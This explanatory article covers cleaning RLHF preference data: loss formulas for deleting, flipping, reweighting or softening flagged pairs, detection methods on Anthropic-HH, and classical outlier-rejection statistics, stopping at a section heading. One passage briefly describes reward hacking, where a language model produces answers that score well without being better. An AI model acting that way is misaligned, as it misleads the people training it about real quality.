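# Cleaning preference data: whether to delete, reweight or relabel flagged examples

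## What is a flagged preference pair, and what can be done with it?

Developers train language models partly on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that records which answer somebody preferred. Some labels are errors, and some record a forced choice between two equally bad answers. Preference data cleaning means finding such pairs and removing or altering them before training. A flagged pair is one that a detection method has marked as likely to harm the resulting model. The developer can delete it, reverse its label, give it less weight in training, soften the label, or keep it as it is.

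Most preference pairs are used to train a reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert describes it as largely concerned with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For much of the data, then, developers have no answer key to check the labels against.

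Annotators may be crowd workers, paid professionals, ordinary chatbot users, or other language models. The interface limits which preferences they can express. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties from early work at the AI company Anthropic. In the Anthropic work, the developers reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model, so training treated faint and strong preferences the same. The chosen answer may also be poor, since it only has to be preferred to the alternative.

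A pair from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, shows how hard a label can be to judge. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. A user wants a program that will read books aloud and mentions that most of the books are in epub format. In the chosen answer, the assistant asks about the user's budget and preferred format. In the rejected answer, it names a program, adds Amazon Kindle as an alternative, and breaks off mid-sentence. Yeh and colleagues think either answer could be preferred, depending on whether one values a precise recommendation later or a quick one now. The label could also be a mistake, since in the chosen answer the assistant asks for a format the user has just given.

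### From a label to a loss

To learn from such a pair, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = s(score of A − score of B), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

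The reward gap D is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training fits the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log s(D) over all pairs, where s is the logistic function. A pair that the model ranks as the annotator did, with D = 2, has a loss of 0.13, while a pair it ranks the other way, with D = −2, has a loss of 2.13.

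Training moves D against the slope of this loss, so the slope matters more than the loss's value. The slope is s(D) − 1, which is always negative, so a recorded label always pushes D upwards. The size of the push is 0.12 at D = 2 and 0.88 at D = −2. At these values, a label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs pushes about seven times as hard as one that agrees with it, even if the contradicting label is a mistake.

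Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, is now popular. It starts from a frozen reference copy of the language model and gives each answer an implicit reward of β log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, p_ref is the probability under the reference copy, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is again −log s(D), where D is now the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it. This weighting amplifies mislabels, but the paper's experiments suggest that it is needed, because without it the language model can degenerate.

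### One formula for every treatment

All the treatments of a flagged pair are settings of a single loss with two dials. Let w be the weight of the pair, and let q be the share of the label that goes to the answer the annotator rejected. Then

loss = w × [−(1 − q) log s(D) − q log s(−D)]

slope in D = w × [s(D) − (1 − q)]

Keeping the pair means setting w = 1 and q = 0, which gives the ordinary loss. Deleting it means setting w = 0. Relabelling, or flipping, sets q = 1, so the other answer counts as preferred. Reweighting changes w but not q. A soft label sets q somewhere between 0 and 1.

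The second dial has been part of the modern technique from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for video games and simulated robots on human comparisons of short clips. They stored each judgement as a probability distribution over the two clips. A clear preference put all the probability on one clip, and a verdict of "equally good" split it evenly (q = 0.5). If the annotator could not compare the clips, they left the pair out of the database (w = 0). They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some errors however large the difference between the clips. That assumption changes the predicted probability for every pair in the same way, so it is separate from both dials.

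Soft labels can come from votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates the share as the average of several binary labels, and lists AI model scores as another source. If eight out of ten annotators pick the same answer, q is 0.2. With only one annotator per pair, the developer has to obtain q in some other way.

Suppose a reward model trained on many other pairs scores the rejected answer about reading programs two points above the chosen one, and a detector flags the pair for this reason. Then D is −2 and s(D) is 0.12.

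| Treatment | w | q | Slope at D = −2 | Slope at D = 0 | Where the pull stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | −0.88 | −0.50 | never; D keeps rising |
| Half weight | 0.5 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.25 | never; D keeps rising |
| Delete | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | no pull at any D |
| Flip | 1 | 1 | +0.12 | +0.50 | never; D keeps falling |
| Even soft label | 1 | 0.5 | −0.38 | 0 | D = 0 |

Training raises D, towards the recorded label, when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. Flipping the label instead of keeping it changes the slope by exactly 1, whatever D is. At D = −2, removing the old label accounts for 0.88 of that change and adding the reversed label for the other 0.12. So once the model already ranks the answers against the label, deleting the pair produces most of the change in slope that flipping it would.

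At larger gaps, flipping the label adds almost nothing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. For one pair, about how to study for a test, the average was −5.86, even though the models had been trained on that label. At that gap, the slope of the loss is −0.997 if the label is kept and +0.003 if it is flipped.

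These figures hold for a model that has already reached the given gap. Often the developer flags pairs with one model and then trains a fresh one on the treated data, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested flipping. A fresh model has no settled ranking, so D starts near zero, where the flipped label pushes with a force of 0.50, as hard as the original label would have pushed in the other direction. If the remaining pairs then drive the gap towards −2, the push fades to 0.12. A flip therefore has the most effect early in training and on pairs whose ranking is little affected by the rest of the data. A wrong flip would also meet the least resistance on those pairs. The slope describes only the push on a pair's own gap, and how far that push changes the scores of other answers depends on the network.

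In the example, half weight and an even soft label give similar slopes, −0.44 and −0.38, but they have different effects as the gap grows. Half weight keeps pushing the gap towards the old label, only more slowly than full weight, and doesn't stop at any finite value. The even soft label pushes the gap towards zero, a tie. At a gap of +1, half weight still pushes the gap up, with a slope of −0.13, while the soft label pushes it back down, with a slope of +0.23. A soft label stops moving the gap where s(D) equals 1 − q, which is a gap of about 1.4 for a split of 80 to 20 in favour of the recorded choice. A developer has reason to lower w if they doubt that the pair deserves attention, and to move q if they think the two answers are about equally good.

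Some recent methods decide automatically how to treat each pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability number for each pair during training. At 1 the label counts in full, at 0 it counts as reversed, and at one half the pair has no effect, as if it had been deleted. A reliability of one half differs from an even soft label because the method mixes the probabilities of the two labels before taking the logarithm. The observed label then has probability 0.5 whatever the gap is, so the slope of the loss is zero.

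Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, instead blend three losses, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. They argue that discarding suspicious pairs wastes signal that a corrected label could supply. The amount of recoverable signal depends on D. If the model being trained already ranks the answers in the opposite order to the label, flipping the label contributes less than 0.50, and the contribution shrinks as the gap widens.

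### Why the treatment matters

The choice among these settings matters more when more pairs are flagged. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a standard tool for finding label errors, on five common datasets and flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the examples. The choice can therefore affect how a model learns from nearly half of a dataset.

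Pan and colleagues argue that optimising a language model against a faulty reward model amplifies the faults, because the language model finds answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists reranking, data filtering and automated evaluation among the other uses of reward models, and errors in the scores affect those uses too.

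A reward error in training one writing style can affect a model's other responses, as happened at OpenAI. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. As The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested it. The case is evidence of how reward errors spread, but not of how often they begin with bad preference labels.

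### Two decisions

A developer cleaning preference data can decide separately which pairs to flag and how to treat them. Yeh and Li (2025) explicitly separate these decisions in *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods. They name each method after how it identifies unreliable pairs, and they test several methods in two variants that use the same flags, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The detector identifies the pairs whose w and q in the formula might need to change, but it does not supply the new values.

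Those values depend on what is wrong with the pair. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, distinguish noise in the label from noise in the answers themselves, such as irrelevant or incoherent text. Flipping the label can only fix the first kind. Two more pairs that Yeh and colleagues took from Anthropic-HH illustrate the difference. In one, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen answer keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Reversing the label corrects this pair. In the other, a user plans to rob a neighbour's house and both answers help with the plan, so reversing the label would still reward a harmful answer.

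The pair about reading programs is harder to judge. If the annotator overlooked the word "epub", flipping the label records the choice they would have made on a second look. But if they prefer an assistant that asks before it recommends, flipping the label records a preference they did not have.

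## How are pairs flagged, and what does a flag measure?

Developers can rarely ask the original annotator to recheck a label, so they compare it with a reference that is easier to obtain, such as a reward model's scores, another language model's verdict, or a small set of trusted pairs. A detector flags the pairs whose labels fit its reference worst, so what a flag means depends on the reference.

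### Checking a label against the rest of the dataset

A developer with only the dataset can use the reward gap. Wang and colleagues trained ten models on the Anthropic-HH pairs, each in a different random order. For about 25% of the pairs, the average gap was negative, which means the models tended to score the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the label. This can happen because one network has to fit all the pairs. If thousands of labels favour answers that address the question, a single label favouring an evasive answer has little effect on the scores.

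The gap measures how well a label fits the other labels, so it cannot reveal a bias that most annotators share. If they usually pick the longer answer, the models learn to favour longer answers, and the pairs with negative gaps will include some where a person chose a short answer for its quality. A model that trains for long enough can also memorise a wrong label, which gives the pair a positive gap and leaves it unflagged.

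Wang and colleagues checked the gaps by comparing the validation pairs' original labels with labels from GPT-4. The two labels matched for only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, against 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. For pairs with gaps near zero, they matched 54.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, possibly because the two answers in such pairs can be very similar. In one pair with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both answers only ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind.

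Confident learning, the method behind the tool Cleanlab, guards against memorised labels by using held-out predictions. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and predicts the labels of the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. In its basic form, the method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class among examples carrying that label. If answers labelled "good" get an average probability of 0.7 of being good, the method flags any answer labelled "bad" that the model gives at least a 0.7 probability of being good. Each model is still trained on the rest of the dataset, so the method can't detect a bias shared across the data.

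Pan and colleagues used this tool to flag 125,334 of the 321,600 examples in Anthropic-HH, or 38.97%. They train their reward models on one answer at a time, so these examples appear to be single answers rather than pairs. This matters because one answer in each pair is labelled rejected even when both are good, and a model that sees that answer alone may predict the opposite label.

This may explain part of the spread between datasets. The flagged share was between 1.4% and 6.1% in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain ratings of individual answers. A low share does not show that the labels are right. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and a rater with consistent habits is easy to predict even when those habits are bad.

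### Using other models as the reference

Outside models can expose a bias that runs through a whole dataset, provided they do not share it. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) counted how many of eight high-scoring reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard agreed with each label in Anthropic-HH. All eight agreed for 37.1% of the pairs, and four to seven agreed for another 37.2%. One to three agreed for 18.7% and none for 7.1%, so roughly 26% of the labels had little or no support.

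When all eight models disagree with a label, the labeling error can be obvious. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs, while the rejected answer suggests a large bed, a pillow and toys.

The eight votes are not fully independent. Five of the models had Anthropic-HH in their training data, and seven build on either Llama 3 or Mistral, so they may share mistakes. The models are also often wrong on hard comparisons, scoring between 50.7% and 76.8% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, where guessing gives 50%.

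A general language model can judge pairs without a reward model. Yeh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate both answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and treated a label as wrong if the rejected answer scored higher. This checks labels against a standard that depends partly on the judge's training and partly on the wording of the prompt. For example, a prompt that asks for detail may favour longer answers.

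### Influence scores

The detectors described so far ask whether a label looks wrong. An influence score estimates whether the pair does harm, by approximating how the loss on a chosen reference set would change if the pair counted slightly more in training. The idea comes from robust statistics. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models with this formula:

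influence of pair i = − g_ref · H⁻¹ g_i

g_i is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and g_ref is the gradient of the total loss on the reference set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Extra weight on the pair pushes the parameters in the direction −g_i, which lowers the pair's loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the resulting shift in the optimal parameters, which is large in directions where the training loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The product with g_ref gives the change in the reference loss. A positive score means that more weight on the pair would raise the reference loss, so the detector flags the pairs with the highest scores.

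For a preference pair, the gradient g_i is the slope from the previous section, s(D) − 1, times the gradient of the reward gap, written ∇D. Substituting this gives

influence of pair i = (1 − s(D)) × (g_ref · H⁻¹ ∇D)

The first factor is how strongly the pair pushes on its own gap, which is large when the model's ranking of the answers contradicts the label and small when it matches. A mislabelled pair that the model has memorised therefore tends to get a small score, as it does with the reward gap. The second factor, which can be positive or negative, estimates whether widening this pair's gap would hurt the model on the reference pairs.

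H is the hardest part to compute because it has a row and a column for every trainable parameter. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million parameters, too many to compute and invert the matrix, so they used an existing approximation, DataInf, which requires only dot products between the gradients of individual pairs. Storing those gradients for 100,000 pairs would still take 15.6 terabytes. They therefore shuffled the entries of each gradient, gave each entry a random sign and summed them in 65,536 bins. This roughly preserves the dot products and cuts the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds.

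### How well influence scores find planted errors

Min and colleagues tested the scores on known errors by reversing some labels in two sets of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. For the length test, they took a random 20% of the pairs and made the longer answer the preferred one, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the flattery test, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how far each answer flattered or simply agreed with the user, then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more flattering answer. Their reference sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter and 171 in which it was less flattering.

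They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen planted error scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
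| Distance from reference pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest reference pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The confidence baseline uses the predicted probability of the recorded label, s(D), so it amounts to the reward gap of a single model. The last two baselines measure distances between the network's internal activations. Min and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence detector found more planted errors than either, though its lead over GPT-4o in the length test was only 5.3%.

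A detector with an AUC of 0.8 still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. At a threshold that caught 80% of the planted length errors, the detector also flagged 33.6% of the untouched pairs. In a set of 15,000 pairs, that is about 5,500 flags, of which about 790, or one in seven, are planted errors. In the flattery test, about one in sixteen flags is a planted error.

Some of the other flags may have marked errors that were already in the data. Min and colleagues therefore ran the detector on the original labels. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, then judged the 100 most suspicious pairs without knowing the original labels. With the short-answer reference set, they opposed the label in 47 cases, supported it in 38 and saw a tie in 15. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they opposed only 13 labels. With the flattery reference set, they opposed 55 labels, against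 33 in a random sample. The scores pick out doubtful labels, but even among the most suspicious pairs, the annotators opposed only about half of the labels.

### How the reference set changes the flags

Changing the reference set can reverse which pairs get flagged. When Min and colleagues replaced the short-answer reference set with pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC in the length test fell from 0.800 to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The planted errors tended to look like the most useful pairs in the dataset, even though the training pairs and their labels had not changed.

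The reference pairs also need to resemble the training data. With pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and answers from a newer model, the AUC was 0.620, even though the preferred answers were again the shorter ones. The number of pairs mattered less, since performance levelled off at about 50 reference pairs for length and 100 for flattery. A reference set this small can be labelled carefully by experts, but the classification of many thousands of pairs as harmful or not then depends on a few dozen judgements.

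The formula may also track influence poorly, because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and neural networks rarely train that far. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations of it on small GPT-2-type language models. They trained each model twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then took test items that only the model trained on the full text got right, and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

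On average they did, but the results varied by test. For the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right construction in tests of phrases such as "there are few cars". The share was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, where a keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were only indirectly related. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could support "the boy hurt himself".

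Sindlinger and colleagues studied language model pretraining, so their percentages do not carry over to reward models, where the planted errors give more direct evidence. Their results still suggest caution about relying on a single flag. A pair can get a high score because it shares an incidental feature with the reference pairs, and the score does not identify that feature.

### How much of Anthropic-HH is noise?

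Several of these methods have produced estimates for the same dataset, Anthropic-HH, or for parts of it.

| Reference | Share of labels it opposes |
|---|---|
| All eight outside reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | 7.1% |
| New annotators, 100 random pairs from the length test (Min and colleagues) | 13% |
| Average of ten models trained on the same pairs (Wang and colleagues) | about 25% |
| At least five of eight outside reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | 25.8% |
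| New annotators, 100 random pairs from the flattery test (Min and colleagues) | 33% |
| Held-out predictions, using Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0%, apparently of single answers |

The estimates range from 7% to 39%, partly because the thresholds differ. The same committee flags 7.1% of pairs if a flag requires a unanimous vote and 25.8% if it requires a majority. Yeh and colleagues also rebuilt the reward-gap detector with eight models of their own, but they chose to flag the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. The original study used a cutoff of zero, which flagged about 25%. Two methods that flag similar shares, such as 25% and 25.8%, may still flag different pairs.

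Each figure is a rate of disagreement with a reference, and would be an error rate only if the reference were always right. Labellers can disagree without either making a mistake. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, two labellers, Alice and Bob, used the same scores for each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. Every label followed exactly from the labeller's weights, yet Bob's labels matched Alice's on only 73% of the pairs. A detector with Alice as its reference could therefore count 27% of Bob's labels as noise.

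People disagree with each other about as often. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among the labellers OpenAI used for training data. A reference that agreed with annotators at these rates would disagree with about 27% to 37% of the labels, and most of the estimates in the table are no higher than that.

### What is in the flagged pairs?

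Finding out how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes requires reading the pairs. Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs at random from each of their four levels of committee support, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Three annotators judged all 160 pairs and explained each verdict in writing. Like the original annotators, they had no strict definition of "better", but they had two extra options, "both are good" and "both are bad".

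The annotators broadly agreed with the committee, supporting a label more often when more of the reward models supported it. Agreement among the annotators, corrected for chance, was only fair to moderate. It was higher on the harmlessness pairs, apparently because the annotators often agreed that both answers were bad. The reward models had no "both bad" option, which may help explain why 39% of harmlessness labels had little or no committee support, compared with 21% of helpfulness labels.

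Yeh and colleagues then studied three kinds of unreliable pair and traced them to six sources:

- **Mislabelling.** The rejected answer is clearly better.
- **A highly subjective request.** A user wants more ideas for San Diego. One answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer.
- **Different criteria.** One annotator values a direct answer, another a follow-up question. The pair about reading programs in the previous section fits this description.
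- **Different thresholds.** The annotators see the same flaws but disagree about how serious they are. Both answers may give poor advice on cooling down, for example, while one has slightly better wording.
- **Harmful suggestions in both answers.** Both explain how to cheat in an exam, for instance.
- **False or irrelevant content in both answers.**

The shares differ sharply between the three kinds of pair:

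| Source | No committee support, and the annotators' majority opposed the label | Majority said "both are bad" | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

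The 64% figure covers only pairs where all eight reward models and a majority of the three new annotators opposed the label. It is not the share of mislabels among all flagged pairs. It is also not the share of all human mistakes that fall into the group without committee support, although the paper later describes it that way when explaining its cleaning method.

The percentages in that column fit a total of 33 pairs, 21 of them mislabelled. If that count is right, about half of the 40 sampled pairs without committee support were mislabelled. Such pairs make up 7.1% of the dataset, so clear mislabels among them would be around 4% of all labels. This estimate is rough, because with 40 pairs the true mislabelled share of the group could easily be anywhere from 38% to 67%. It also leaves out mislabels among pairs that had some committee support. Still, it is far below the 26% of labels that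 the committee's majority opposed.

Mislabelling is almost absent from the other two columns. Subjective requests, different criteria or different thresholds accounted for 94% of the cases where the annotators disagreed. Three quarters of the pairs where the majority called both answers bad contained two harmful answers or two false or irrelevant ones.

*Position* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the essay discussed in the previous section, also identifies several sources of unreliable human feedback. It adds drift over time and dependence on context to the list. A reference from a later period or another setting could therefore disagree with a label that was right when the annotator gave it.

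Even identifying clear mislabels takes judgement. In one example from Yeh and colleagues, a user asks how best to organise a funeral service for a friend who has lost a relative. The chosen answer recommends contacting a funeral service provider, while the rejected answer suggests first finding out what the friend has already decided and offering to help with the arrangements. Yeh and colleagues count the label as a mistake because the rejected answer shows more respect for the friend, but an annotator who wanted a short, practical reply might still prefer the chosen one.

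The board-game pair from the previous section is also less clear in the full transcript. The user asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?", which could mean other board games. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but still call the label a mistake, because the chosen answer offers to invent a game instead of recommending one.

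## What does statistics say about throwing out outliers?

Scientists who repeat a measurement sometimes get one reading far from the others and must decide whether to include it in the average. Statisticians have argued about that decision since the nineteenth century. Their answers apply only partly to flagged preference pairs, but they explain why deleting data can help even when some of it is sound, and how deletion can mislead.

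*Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) begins with the reasons why readings differ, using the example of a study of the heights of people employed at a particular place. Some of the spread is inherent variability, the real differences in height that would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Some is measurement error, such as a misread scale or an arithmetic mistake. The rest is execution error, which covers any other gap between what the investigators meant to do and what they did, such as measuring someone who doesn't work there.

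More careful work reduces measurement and execution error but not inherent variability, which changes only if the population under study changes. If an investigator deletes the tallest employee from the data, the spread of heights narrows, but it then describes a different workforce.

According to Anscombe, an investigator who knows that a gross error caused an outlier, and cannot correct the error, may discard the reading and forget it. If the outlier reflects something unusual in the population, the investigator may still leave it out of the main calculation but should report it next to the result, a point on which Anscombe refers to the statistician William Kruskal. Usually nobody can check directly which case applies, so the investigator has to guess.

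### From Bessel's refusal to fixed rules

In 1838 the astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the rest. He gave every completed observation equal weight because he thought any other policy would make the results arbitrary.

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability in 1852, and William Chauvenet gave a simpler version in 1863. If the data are sound and normally distributed, either rule rejects at least one reading in roughly half of all datasets, whatever their size. That is about one reading in 40 for a set of 20, and one in 2,000 for a set of 1,000.

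In 1884 Wright proposed rejecting any reading more than 3.37 standard deviations from the fitted value, whatever the size of the dataset. If the errors follow the normal curve, this removes only about one sound reading in a thousand, so Wright expected it to do little damage.

Later statisticians treated rejection as a significance test and mostly chose rules that would reject something in about 5% of sound datasets. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained why they should control the rejection rate. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, had already warned that controlling false rejections is not enough to make a rule efficient. A rule that never rejects anything makes no false rejections, but it doesn't help with bad data.

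### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe compared a rejection rule to a householder's fire insurance. A householder wants to know what the policy costs, how much it pays after a fire, and how likely a fire is. For a rejection rule, the cost and the payment both take the form of estimation error. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, defined them as follows, where the error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value:

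premium = (error with the rule − error of the plain mean) / error of the plain mean, when every reading is sound

protection = (error of the plain mean − error with the rule) / error of the plain mean, when one reading is bad

Suppose a chemist measures a quantity four times, using a method with a known standard deviation of 1.0. The true value is 10.0, and the readings are 10.2, 9.7, 10.1 and 16.0, with a mean of 11.5. Anscombe calculated that, for samples of four, deleting readings more than 2.80 standard deviations from the mean increases the variance of the estimate by 2% when no reading is faulty. The last reading is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the chemist deletes it, and the mean of the other three is 10.0.

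When all four readings are sound, the plain mean has an average squared error of 0.25, and the rule raises it to 0.255. When one of the four is off by 6, the plain mean's average squared error is 2.5. By Anscombe's approximate formula, the rule lowers that to about 0.38, a reduction of about 85%. The rule therefore reduces the error overall if more than about one sample in 425 contains such a mistake, so the chemist can see that it is worthwhile without knowing the rate of mistakes precisely.

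The rule does little harm to good data because, with this cut-off, it deletes only about one sound reading in 800. The detectors in the previous section flagged far more, up to 39% of the examples in Anthropic-HH. Deleting on that scale could still be worthwhile, depending on how much worse a model performs when a developer deletes thousands of sound pairs.

The chemist also knew the standard deviation in advance. Otherwise, they would have had to estimate the normal spread from the readings themselves, and three readings are too few for that. Anscombe worked out the rule for that case at a 2% premium. It would delete an extreme reading only if it lay more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme did. He called this rule "utterly useless and absurd".

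### Keeping the outlier but limiting its pull

Guttman and Smith compared deleting a suspect reading with two rules that move it closer to the others. Winsorising replaces it with the nearest reading that the rule retains. In the example, 16.0 becomes 10.2 and the mean is 10.05. Semi-Winsorising moves the reading only as far as the cut-off, which here is 14.3, and the mean is 11.08. These figures use a single cut-off to show how the rules differ, whereas Guttman and Smith gave each rule its own cut-off so that all three had the same premium.

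Around 1960 the statistician John Tukey shifted attention from single outliers to whole datasets. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits him with recognising how badly some standard methods handle small departures from their assumptions. Tukey modelled these departures as contamination, with most observations coming from one distribution and a small share from another.

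For example, suppose 90% of readings come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% from a curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the mean is then 1.8 times as large as with clean data. In large clean samples, the median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's, but at this level of contamination the two are about equal. A rejection rule would remove only some of the contaminating readings, because about two thirds of them lie within three of the clean curve's standard deviations from the centre and look like ordinary data.

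Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reliable under such conditions. In *Robust Statistics*, the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee (1989) used 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour to explain the approach to chemists. Twenty-two of them lie between 2.2 and 3.77 micrograms per gram. The other two are 5.28 and 28.95, and the larger one may be 2.895 with a misplaced decimal point.

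The committee recommended weights that Peter Huber had introduced. If m is the current estimate, σ a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and c a constant, usually 1.5, then a reading x gets

weight = 1 if |x − m| ≤ cσ

weight = cσ / |x − m| otherwise

The chemist computes the weighted mean, uses it as the new m, and repeats until the value settles. For the copper data, m settles at 3.205 and σ at 0.674, so readings above 4.22 lose weight. The 5.28 gets a weight of 0.49 and the 28.95 a weight of 0.04. Weight times distance from m is about 1.01 for both, so they affect the estimate equally. The committee showed that this gives the same result as replacing both readings with 4.22. The estimate would also be the same if the 28.95 had been recorded as 289.5.

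With a redescending estimator, a reading's pull on the estimate first grows with distance, then weakens, and finally reaches zero. Tukey's biweight gives a reading x the weight (1 − (x − m)²/k²)² if it lies within k of the estimate m, and zero otherwise. Huber thought the biweight's pull fell off too steeply and preferred earlier designs by Frank Hampel. Some losses for preference data give examples a pull with the same general shape.

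The table compares these treatments on the copper data. The row for the biweight sets k to five times the committee's σ.

| Treatment | What happens to 5.28 | What happens to 28.95 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | full weight | full weight | 4.28 |
| Delete both outliers | weight 0 | weight 0 | 3.11 |
| Trim two readings at each end | weight 0 | weight 0 | 3.21 |
| Winsorise two readings at each end | becomes 3.77 | becomes 3.77 | 3.19 |
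| Huber weights | weight 0.49 | weight 0.04 | 3.21 |
| Biweight | weight 0.37 | weight 0 | 3.17 |

The methods that greatly reduce the influence of the 28.95 reading give estimates within 0.10 of each other. They differ more in how they handle a borderline reading. The committee noted that if the second-largest reading had been 4.77 instead of 5.28, the usual test would have kept it, and the mean after rejection would have been 3.19 instead of 3.11. With Huber's weights, both values give the same estimate because both are above 4.22.

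Tukey favoured Winsorising because he wanted to reduce the influence of extreme values without dropping them. Huber recounts that trimming later turned out to do exactly this. If a very high reading is added to a sample and a fixed number of readings are trimmed from each end, the new reading is removed, but one that would otherwise have been trimmed is kept. The estimate therefore still rises by a limited amount.

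All the robust methods also change what the chemist estimates. The committee described its result as the mean of the "reliable" observations and warned that this only makes sense if they form the majority. It noted that in some trials the outliers are the only valid observations. Anscombe argued that when most of the variation is real, an investigator who wants to know how much a farm or factory produces needs the mean yield, including the extreme values, rather than the median.

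The statistician George Box preferred to leave the data alone and build a model that accounts for outliers. Tukey advised routinely running standard and robust methods side by side and thinking hard when they disagree enough to matter. A developer could do the same with reward models trained on raw and cleaned preference data.

### When outliers distort the test for outliers

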